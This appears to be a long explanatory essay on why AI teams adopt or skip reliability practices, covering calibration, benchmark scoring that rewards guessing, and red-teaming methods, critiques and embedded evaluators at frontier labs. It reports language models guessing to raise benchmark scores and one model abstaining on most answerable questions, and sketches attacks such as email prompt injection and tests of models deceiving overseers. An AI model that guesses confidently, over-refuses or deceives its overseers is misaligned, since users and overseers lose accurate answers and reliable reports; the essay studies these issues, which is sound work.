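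Even then, a detector with a low share of correct alerts may be worth using. If each review costs $1, the team in the base-rate example spends about $64 for every real case it finds. That is too much for an app that sorts holiday photos, but it could be well worth paying if a missed case meant a wrong diagnosis. The team would also have to account for OOD inputs that the model handles correctly, because flagging those prevents no harm.

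Where engineers can name the unsuitable inputs and collect examples, as VUNO did, non-adoption looks more like the result of a barrier. The classifier takes little compute and makes few mistakes, but somebody has to realise that the problem is solvable, gather the images and connect the classifier to the system. Medical software suppliers are better placed to do this than individual hospitals, and they could turn the classifier on by default.

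A team that doesn't know which situation it is in can run a detector on a week of past inputs and, without acting on the alerts, have someone check a random sample of 200 of them. If the detector performs like the one in the base-rate example, about three of the 200 alerts will be real.

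## Calibration

General detectors of unfamiliar inputs often work too badly to be worth running, but a model's overconfidence is usually easy to fix. Engineers can often bring a model's confidence much closer to how often it is right by choosing a single number after training. If many teams still skip this step, difficulty alone can't explain why.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

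The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer runs the model on labelled examples that it did not learn from, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 65%. It gets 80% of the first group right and 60% of the second. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

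Most of that error comes from the confident predictions. A team that accepted all 600 without checking them would expect 30 mistakes and get 120.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) points out that calibration is separate from accuracy. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a doctor find the sick ones. Engineers therefore also measure accuracy, or use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). The Brier score gets worse if a model is badly calibrated or uninformative.

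Calibration is harder to measure when a model predicts a quantity, such as how many days a delivery will take. An engineer might check that 95% of deliveries arrive within the model's 95% intervals, but a model could pass by always predicting "between 0 and 100 days". *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results for the same correction. As with fairness metrics, a team could report only the measure that made its model look good.

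### A fix with one parameter

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c/T) / Σ_k e^(z_k/T).

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.94. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.74. The engineer chooses the temperature that best fits labelled validation examples. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

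*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that calibration was getting worse even as neural networks made fewer mistakes. It recommended temperature scaling as the simplest remedy and often the most effective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends temperature scaling and includes a short program that does it.

Software has been available for years too. Scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, has offered Platt scaling since 2015. For a two-class model, Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and temperature scaling is the same method without the added number.

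Engineers who used neural networks had less choice. Pintz, Sicking and colleagues searched 180 code repositories for *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022) and found 11 toolkits for estimating uncertainty. Only two could recalibrate an existing model's estimates, and one of those worked only for models that predict quantities. But an engineer who can write a neural network can also implement temperature scaling, so the lack of toolkits was probably a minor obstacle.

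Temperature scaling can still give staff more work, because too few answers go to human review when a model is overconfident. If a team automatically accepts answers with a confidence above 0.9, the prediction in the example passes before the correction but needs human review afterwards.

### Where people calibrate

Weather forecasting is the classic example of calibration in use. Forecasters can take all the days for which they predicted a 30% chance of rain and count how often it rained. They find out the next day whether it rained, and the public wants the probability from them.

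Online advertising also depends on accurate probabilities. If a company predicts a 3% chance of a click worth $2, it values showing the advertisement at 6 cents. If the real chance is 2%, showing it is worth only 4 cents, and a company that pays 5 cents loses an average of 1 cent each time. As early as 2013, Google engineers described correcting their click predictions.

Uncertainty estimation is widely studied in medicine but apparently used much less. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list 94 public clinical datasets that researchers use to develop or test ways of estimating uncertainty. They also write that using such methods in clinical applications "is not common practice". That claim relies on two earlier papers, from 2019 and 2024, and covers uncertainty methods in general, many of which are far more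 complicated than temperature scaling. Wibbeke and colleagues also describe adoption in safety-critical applications as limited, partly because it is hard to judge whether an uncertainty estimate is any good.

There is less evidence about ordinary companies. The companies that Hopkins and Booth interviewed mostly found other ways to deal with overconfidence, and calibration was not among the main answers in Zimelewicz and colleagues' survey of monitoring. It is reasonable to infer that few teams recalibrate their models, but neither study measured this directly.

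### Teams that don't need it

Some teams lose nothing by skipping calibration. An app that sorts holiday photos uses only the model's top answer, which temperature scaling doesn't change.

A team can also set a good threshold without calibrated scores. If it wants to accept only answers that are right at least 95% of the time, it can look at past predictions, find that answers scored above 0.99 meet the target, and use 0.99. Agarwal and colleagues chose their threshold for children's X-rays this way. Calibrating a two-class model with temperature scaling leaves its predictions in the same order of confidence, so any threshold on the corrected scores has an equivalent on the original ones. With more classes, the order can change somewhat.

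Calibration matters when someone treats a model's score as a probability. A doctor may read an 88% score as an 88% chance of disease, and an insurer may multiply a score by the cost of a claim. Calibration also matters when a team has too few past cases to choose a separate threshold for each decision.

### Language models before and after training on rewards

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and in post-training the developer makes it more useful, often by rewarding good answers.

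Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that if a simple rescaling of the probabilities would make them fit the text better, the model isn't yet at its optimum, and further training will tend to make that correction. Post-training has a different goal and can undo this calibration. The paper reproduces a 2023 OpenAI result in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards.

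A model with calibrated probabilities can still make things up. If it has no information about somebody's birthday, it might correctly give each date a probability of about 1/365. But when it generates an answer, it picks one date, which will almost certainly be wrong. Under the assumptions of Kalai and colleagues' theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. To avoid this, a model has to learn to answer only when one answer is probable enough.

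Rewards for right answers don't teach this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that training a model with rewards only for correctness often makes its calibration worse. They had the model state its confidence q after each answer, and added a Brier score to the reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

y − (q − y)².

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it is rewarded only for correctness, its expected reward is 0.60 whatever confidence it states. Under the new reward, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration. A company that trains its own models can use the method,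 but a downstream developer who rents a model can't.

### What a downstream developer can see

The usual way to calibrate a language model requires the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the words and parts of words it produces. Developers who run a downloaded model can calculate these probabilities, but those who use a hosted model depend on the supplier to return them. In 2025, OpenAI returned them for some models, but generally not when the models reasoned before answering, and Anthropic did not return them at all. Suppliers change these rules, so developers who need the probabilities should check before choosing a model.

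Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to use particular words, but developers usually care about the meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model assessing a patient. The model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 with one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 when the prompt is reworded. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the patient is urgent, and their combined probability is 0.60 each time. The developer has to add up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then correct the total using cases with known answers.

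A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. In Dixon's tests of two models on economic and financial text, the probabilities the models assigned to phrases were a better guide than the confidence numbers they printed. The corrected estimates were also mostly stable when he reworded the prompt, although the order of the evidence still affected them. This evidence is limited because it covers only two models and one kind of text. Still, a model generates a figure like "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so a developer should check these figures against real outcomes before relying on them.

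Developers without token probabilities can train a second model to predict, from only the text of the question and answer, whether a language model's answer is right, as Ulmer (2024) did in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*. This works with any hosted model, but it requires a collection of questions with known answers and is far more work than fitting one temperature.

### Why tests reward guessing

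In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing partly because the industry's tests don't penalize wrong answers.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when p is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

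The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that random guessing earns points on these tests whatever the model knows. With four options, it scores 25% on average, while randomly guessing someone's birthday scores almost nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

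p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above the stated threshold. The table shows the expected score at three levels of p.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
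| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The penalty represents the loss a wrong answer would cause in real use, so a medical test could have a higher threshold than a pub quiz.

A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested whether scoring affects which safeguards look worthwhile. It used four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

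| Model | Accuracy without the safeguard | Accuracy with it | Score with a penalty of 1, without the safeguard | Score with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A company would have rejected the safeguard for every model if it cared only about accuracy, but adopted it for every model if it deducted a point for each wrong answer. Because the safeguard was the same in both cases, this is unusually direct evidence that a measure of success can discourage the use of a helpful technique, although Kalai and colleagues didn't study any company's actual choices.

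The scores in the table are for models that did not know about the penalty. When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So developers can get some of the benefit by telling a model how bad a wrong answer would be. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard even when told the rule, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

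### Objections to penalising wrong answers

A model can also abstain too much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which some questions had no right option. ChatGPT Astra had the best overall results of the models tested, but it declined to answer 63% of the questions that did have a right option. If half the questions had one, its overall abstention rate of 69% implies that it declined about 74% of the others, so it was only a little more likely to abstain when no option was right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained too little, on about 1% of questions. A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to recognise which answers are doubtful.

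Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model might learn to be careful in tests that mention penalties and keep guessing elsewhere. Their scoring also has only three outcomes, whereas people often want a tentative answer such as "probably in the autumn". And the right penalty depends on the task. A wrong guess does little harm when a programmer can test the code in a few seconds, so a penalty of 9 would make a coding assistant decline to answer too often.

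Better models with web search would make fewer mistakes, but some questions have no findable answer, and accuracy scores would still reward guessing on those.

### What has changed in benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that the main scoreboards have to change, because adding a few separate tests of uncertainty isn't enough. At least one main scoreboard has changed. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. The company then added the test to version 4.0 of its main index of model ability, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports, and removed three others, including the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. Anthropic used a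 similar net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and the best scored 13. By late 2026, the best score was 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a version of the benchmark that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

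Different models now lead on accuracy and net score. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong and declines about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong and leaves most of the rest unanswered. A developer who chose by accuracy would get about nine more right answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

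Part of the rise in the top score must come from models knowing more rather than from the new scoring. But greater knowledge doesn't explain why Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, and declines or gives a partial answer to the rest. Developers can evidently train models to do this when they want to.

### Whether users want to see uncertainty

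A company may worry that customers will prefer a competitor's product that sounds more certain. Bhatt and colleagues argue that showing uncertainty can help people decide when to trust a model, but that showing it poorly can make this harder. In their example, a program shows doctors a 95% interval for the stage of a patient's breast cancer. The intervals are so wide that many healthy patients look like they might have early cancer, and the doctors start to override the program every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower interval, covering the middle half of the likely values, might have served those doctors better.

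Calibration can help a program decide when to ask a person for help, even if users never see a probability. For example, a program could ask a doctor to take over whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An underconfident program will keep interrupting the doctor about cases it has got right, while an overconfident one will fail to hand over some cases it has got wrong, so patients may get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they need.

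### When the data change

An engineer fits the temperature to past data, so it may be wrong for inputs unlike the training data or for a different group of patients. Suppose a hospital calibrates a program on patients of whom 30% have a disease, then uses it for screening, where only 3% do. Even if sick patients' X-rays look the same in both groups, and healthy patients' X-rays do too, the scores will be far too high. The odds of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray have fallen from 0.30/0.70 to 0.03/0.97, about 7% of their former level. A score of 50%, which used to be accurate, now corresponds to about a 7% chance of disease.

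The hospital can correct this if it knows how common the disease is in the new group. Other changes are harder to correct because nobody knows their effect in advance. Bhatt and colleagues report that deep ensembles, in which engineers train several models and compare their predictions, stay calibrated when data change. But ensembles are among the methods that need the most computation, since the team has to train and run every model.

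Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. The engineer uses labelled examples to find a cut-off that 90% of right answers pass, and the system then returns every answer that passes it. The set contains the right answer about 90% of the time, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones. Text breaks the usual assumptions because each word depends on the words before it. Ulmer developed a version for text generation with weaker assumptions.

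These failures are a reason to recalibrate regularly, which requires new labelled cases. The main difficulty is finding out what happened in each case. A weather forecaster gets labels every day, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and it may never learn this about patients whom the program cleared.

### Why incentives matter most

Weak incentives are probably the main barrier to calibration. The method is easy to apply, and a team that trains its own classifier already has the logits and some labelled data. But its managers and customers usually judge the model by its accuracy, which calibration doesn't improve. If calibration sends more cases to human reviewers, the team pays for the extra reviews immediately, while the harm from overconfident mistakes may fall on someone else.

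Weather forecasters and advertising companies fit this explanation, because inaccurate probabilities damage the forecasters' reputation and cost the companies money. But both also get quick feedback, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The experiment with four language models is better evidence, since only the scoring changed.

A second barrier is that many developers who build on language models can't see the probabilities they would need to correct. A supplier could remove this barrier by publishing how often its model is right at each level of stated confidence, but has little reason to while customers compare models by accuracy.

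## Red-teaming

The amount of work a technique takes doesn't alone determine whether companies use it. Large AI companies now red-team their models before release, although this can take skilled people months and often produces embarrassing results. Few teams seem to calibrate their classifiers, even though they can do it by choosing a single number. But a company can red-team a product, announce this and change nothing, so we have to look at what happens after the testing.

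### The steps of an exercise

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that summarises its users' email. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how Microsoft's AI red team works. The steps below draw on that account and on the planning questions that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recommends.

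The team first writes down which version of the assistant it will test, which guardrails are on, and which harms matter most. Microsoft's team starts from a possible harm, such as a stranger getting hold of private messages, and works backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. The company should also decide at this point what result would delay the launch, because everybody has a reason to call a problem tolerable once the launch date is close.

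The threat model describes who might cause the harm, what they can access and what they want. For the email assistant, this might be a scammer who can only send the user a message containing a hidden prompt injection. A threat model can also cover people who mean no harm. Microsoft's testers have played users in distress who turn to a chatbot for help, because a bad reply can hurt such users.

Next the company chooses testers, who can be its own staff, outside specialists, paid members of the public or other language models. The choice affects what the testers find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, paid members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Specialists had more time and explored risks in more detail.

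The testers then probe the system by trying an input, studying the reply and changing their approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often work as well as attacks that require calculations inside the model. They also recommend testing the whole product. In one exercise, an AI video service relied on outdated, ordinary video software that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems.

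Free software can do some of the probing. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies test prompts, rewrites them in different forms, sends them to the system and scores the replies. Nvidia's Garak tries known kinds of attack on a model and lists the ones that worked. People still have to decide which harms matter for the product.

Somebody also has to decide which replies count as failures. A second language model can recognise hate speech fairly well, but Microsoft's team relies on experts to judge replies about subjects such as medicine. Because a model's replies vary, testers should send the same input many times. If an input causes a failure with probability p, the chance of getting at least one failure in n attempts is

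1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 2%, a single attempt will nearly always miss the problem, while 50 attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it.

The testers report how to reproduce each failure, how often it happened and what harm it could do. At Microsoft, the team that built the product is responsible for fixing the failures. The video service's team updated the outdated software and cut it off from the rest of the network.

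Finally, the testers test the model again, because a repair may block only the exact wording they used, or may cause a new problem. Microsoft went through several rounds of testing and repair with its Phi-3 language models. Even a retest that turns up no failures is limited evidence. If an input still gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, 50 attempts will produce none about 95% of the time, but a million users who each send it once will get about 1,000.

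### How it differs from a benchmark and an audit

In a benchmark, every model gets the same inputs, so engineers can compare the scores. Red-teamers adapt to what they find, so the number of failures depends on who tested the model and for how long. If one team finds 10 failures in one model and another team finds 20 in a second model, the second model isn't necessarily worse.

Red-teamers can find harms that no benchmark covers yet. Microsoft's testers, for example, connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Once testers know about a harm like this, they can write benchmark questions about it.

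In an audit, an independent party compares a system or a company with a stated standard and gives a verdict. A red team has no such standard, and it can't certify that a product is safe just because it found no faults. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning by Wood and Duggan that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. This is plausible, since engineers have little reason to tell a tester about a fault that will count against them.

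### Why it spread so quickly

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), few people in AI had heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. The simplest score for out-of-distribution detection was already six years old when ChatGPT appeared, and temperature scaling was five, but neither has ever gained attention so quickly.

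Red-teaming can begin without changing the model, because testers only need to send it inputs. Engineers don't have to give up accuracy or rebuild anything before the first results come in. The results are also easy to show to other people, a trait Rogers linked to faster adoption. A manager who would struggle to interpret a calibration error of 0.11 can understand a screenshot of a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

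Red-teaming was also an established job that companies could copy, and those with a security department could extend a role they already had. The Prussian army adopted a war game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and the US National Security Agency had red teams testing its classified systems in the 1980s. Microsoft built its AI red team in 2018 from its existing red-teaming work.

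Governments then asked for red-teaming. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act still requires simulated attacks on the most capable models.

No study has separated these causes, and the vagueness of the term "red-teaming" probably also helped it spread. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 research papers and found that the label covered everything from people typing prompts by hand to programs that search for attacks automatically. Some companies had used it for open-ended sessions exploring what a new model could do. Such a broad term lets more organisations truthfully say that they do red-teaming, so its rapid spread was partly the spread of the word rather than of a particular practice.

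### How far it has spread

The evidence is strongest for frontier labs. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, help plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five bodies that had worked on such tests, including the American and British AI safety institutes.

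According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the non-profit, which evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models in early 2026 so that it could look for problems. Some of this work measures what a model can do rather than trying to make it fail, so not all of it is red-teaming.

Among other firms, Microsoft has published the clearest figures on red-teaming. By October 2024, its red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Few companies have a permanent team like this. Reuel and colleagues surveyed companies on technical measures that included red-teaming, and the average large company had fully introduced only about a third of them.

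Downstream developers seem to do much less red-teaming. Most of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed tested their model's safety in some way, but only 5% of the open-source agents Dai and colleagues examined came with tests that deliberately attacked the agent.

A downstream developer can't rely on the supplier's red-teaming alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one company might use a model to help customers write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patient records, where a mistake can do far more harm. Some developers are still right to skip red-teaming. If a tool only suggests titles for internal documents, receives no text from outsiders and can't take actions, testers would probably find very little worth fixing.

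### Where the test prompts come from

Many testers start from a collection of prompts someone else wrote. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with such collections, of whom 12 had made their own and 10 reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about the public collections that engineers can download than about what companies do in private.

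People who reused a prompt collection usually accepted its definition of harm, but one participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Those who wrote their own prompts had to make similar judgements. One team collecting social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

Collections can also be repetitive. One participant said that BeaverTails, a popular one, contains many rewordings of the same harmful request. Repetition can distort the attack success rate, which researchers often report and which is the share of prompts that get a harmful reply. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts reword a single request, which the model always refuses, and the other ten each make a different request, which it always answers. The attack success rate is 10%, although the model answered ten of the 11 distinct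 requests.

Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single messages. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation in which the user hides the purpose, and single-message tests can't detect this.

Participants also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. If a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with invented ones that wouldn't work, some would call the attack successful because the model cooperated, and others wouldn't because nobody could use the answer. One participant's simplest automatic scorer only searched for harmful words, and he knew it often flagged harmless responses and missed harmful ones. None of the 22 participants had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

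A bank could test its chatbot with a well-known collection of red-teaming prompts, get a low attack success rate, and still miss that the chatbot misleads customers about overdraft fees, because no prompt in the collection concerns overdrafts.

### The charge of theatre

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises that had become public by early 2024. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers of only three published specific examples of what they had found. The companies proposed or made fixes but often left out the details, so outsiders could seldom tell whether a problem had gone away.

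"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that offering red-teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

The six cases are weaker evidence for this than they might seem. A company that fixes a fault doesn't need to cancel the release, so the exercises could have worked perfectly even though none stopped a release. The cases also come from news stories and company reports, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do better work in private. In all six, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The testing was therefore real, but it is unclear what the companies did with the results.

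Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their account of Microsoft's red-teaming partly in answer to such scepticism. It responds well to the complaint that red-teaming has no clear method, because it specifies the product, the attacker, the weakness and the harm in each case. It also avoids overpromising, since they hold that no system can be completely secure and that the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

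"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" is a weaker answer to the complaint about results. Only one of its five case studies, about a video service, describes a repair. The paper doesn't report how many findings the product teams fixed or whether any finding delayed a launch. The researchers worked for Microsoft and may not have been free to disclose this.

### When managers want the defenders to win

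The most detailed evidence of what can go wrong inside a company comes from China. Ren, Cheon and Li's *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

Red-teaming usually started late. Eleven participants said it started after the software was built, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem means redesigning the product and missing the launch date, so managers have a strong reason to hope red-teaming doesn't find one.

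One participant's team was testing a weather prediction system and found a way to pause the sensors that fed it. The defenders, called the blue team, had no way to fix this. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the participant said. Another participant's boss started hinting at the same thing on the fifth day of testing.

The testers were often in a poor position to argue. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

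Elsewhere the testing went ahead but was narrow. One participant was an outside expert invited to test a government-developed bot. The expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and tried to make the bot produce them. An engineer at an online shop said the company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry but didn't want to be the least.

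Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decoupling that help explain these cases. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as when managers halt a test that is going too well. The second, means-ends decoupling, occurs when people follow a policy faithfully but it doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a tester could carefully check all 5,000 terms and never notice that the system gives dangerous medical advice. A regulator who asked for proof of testing would notice a halted test more easily than a thorough test of the wrong things.

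Some of the constraints were unintentional. Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in places those colleagues had already considered. Eleven participants had hoped automated tools would help, but avoided the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Few of the testers used any research on the people who would use the product, and when interviewers asked whom they were protecting, the answers were vague. This is one reason harms went unnoticed until after release. Psychologists advised one company that was building an AI therapist, and their questionnaires worked well in clinics. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI gave them the questionnaires, and long ones risked making some users anxious. Another participant's user survey suggested that older people who get false information from an AI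 once are unlikely to trust it again. Neither problem involved an attack, so a tester looking only for attacks would have missed both.

These findings may not apply elsewhere. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common such pressure is, and a Chinese list of forbidden terms enforces political limits as well as safety. But a product manager anywhere would be unhappy to learn about a design fault a week before launch. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when faults are easier to fix and finding one doesn't threaten the launch date.

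### Whether findings change a release

If adoption means acting on the results, a company has adopted red-teaming only when the findings can change what it releases. The company might delay the release, add a filter, retrain the model or leave out a feature. Microsoft's video service meets this standard, but the weather project doesn't. The six public exercises are hard to classify because the companies disclosed so little about the repairs.

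Majumdar and colleagues argue that a company has to record each problem, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair hasn't caused another problem. Without this, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect a company to repair everything. Suppose a red team reports 40 problems, and the company fixes and retests 25, accepts 10 with written reasons, and postpones a feature because of the other 5. That would be good evidence of adoption. An announcement only that a company "conducted extensive red-teaming" doesn't show whether it fixed any of the problems found.

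Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal red team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants the release. An outside team may be more willing to recommend it but usually has no power to block the release.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late, because the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and some of the worst risks arise during that time. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testers can't learn about these by prompting the finished product.

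In autumn 2026, two frontier labs agreed to let assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The assessors will do some red-teaming and will also examine the companies' own tests and procedures, which is closer to an audit.

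The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on a Ukrainian news report of Anthropic's announcement (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*) and on publications by two of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

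| Assessor and company | People and time | Access | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, about the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto; Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories, and METR can say whether it thinks they are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
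| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of past runs | Its own report, but nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use; OpenAI can request cuts |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which avoids the conflict of interest that Anderson saw in evaluators paid by the vendor. But OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

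METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an early sign of how much outsiders will learn. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the narrow categories in its October announcement. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

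That may be a good reason, and METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and how they affected its findings. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but this is better than relying on a company's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and had less reason to judge it favorably.

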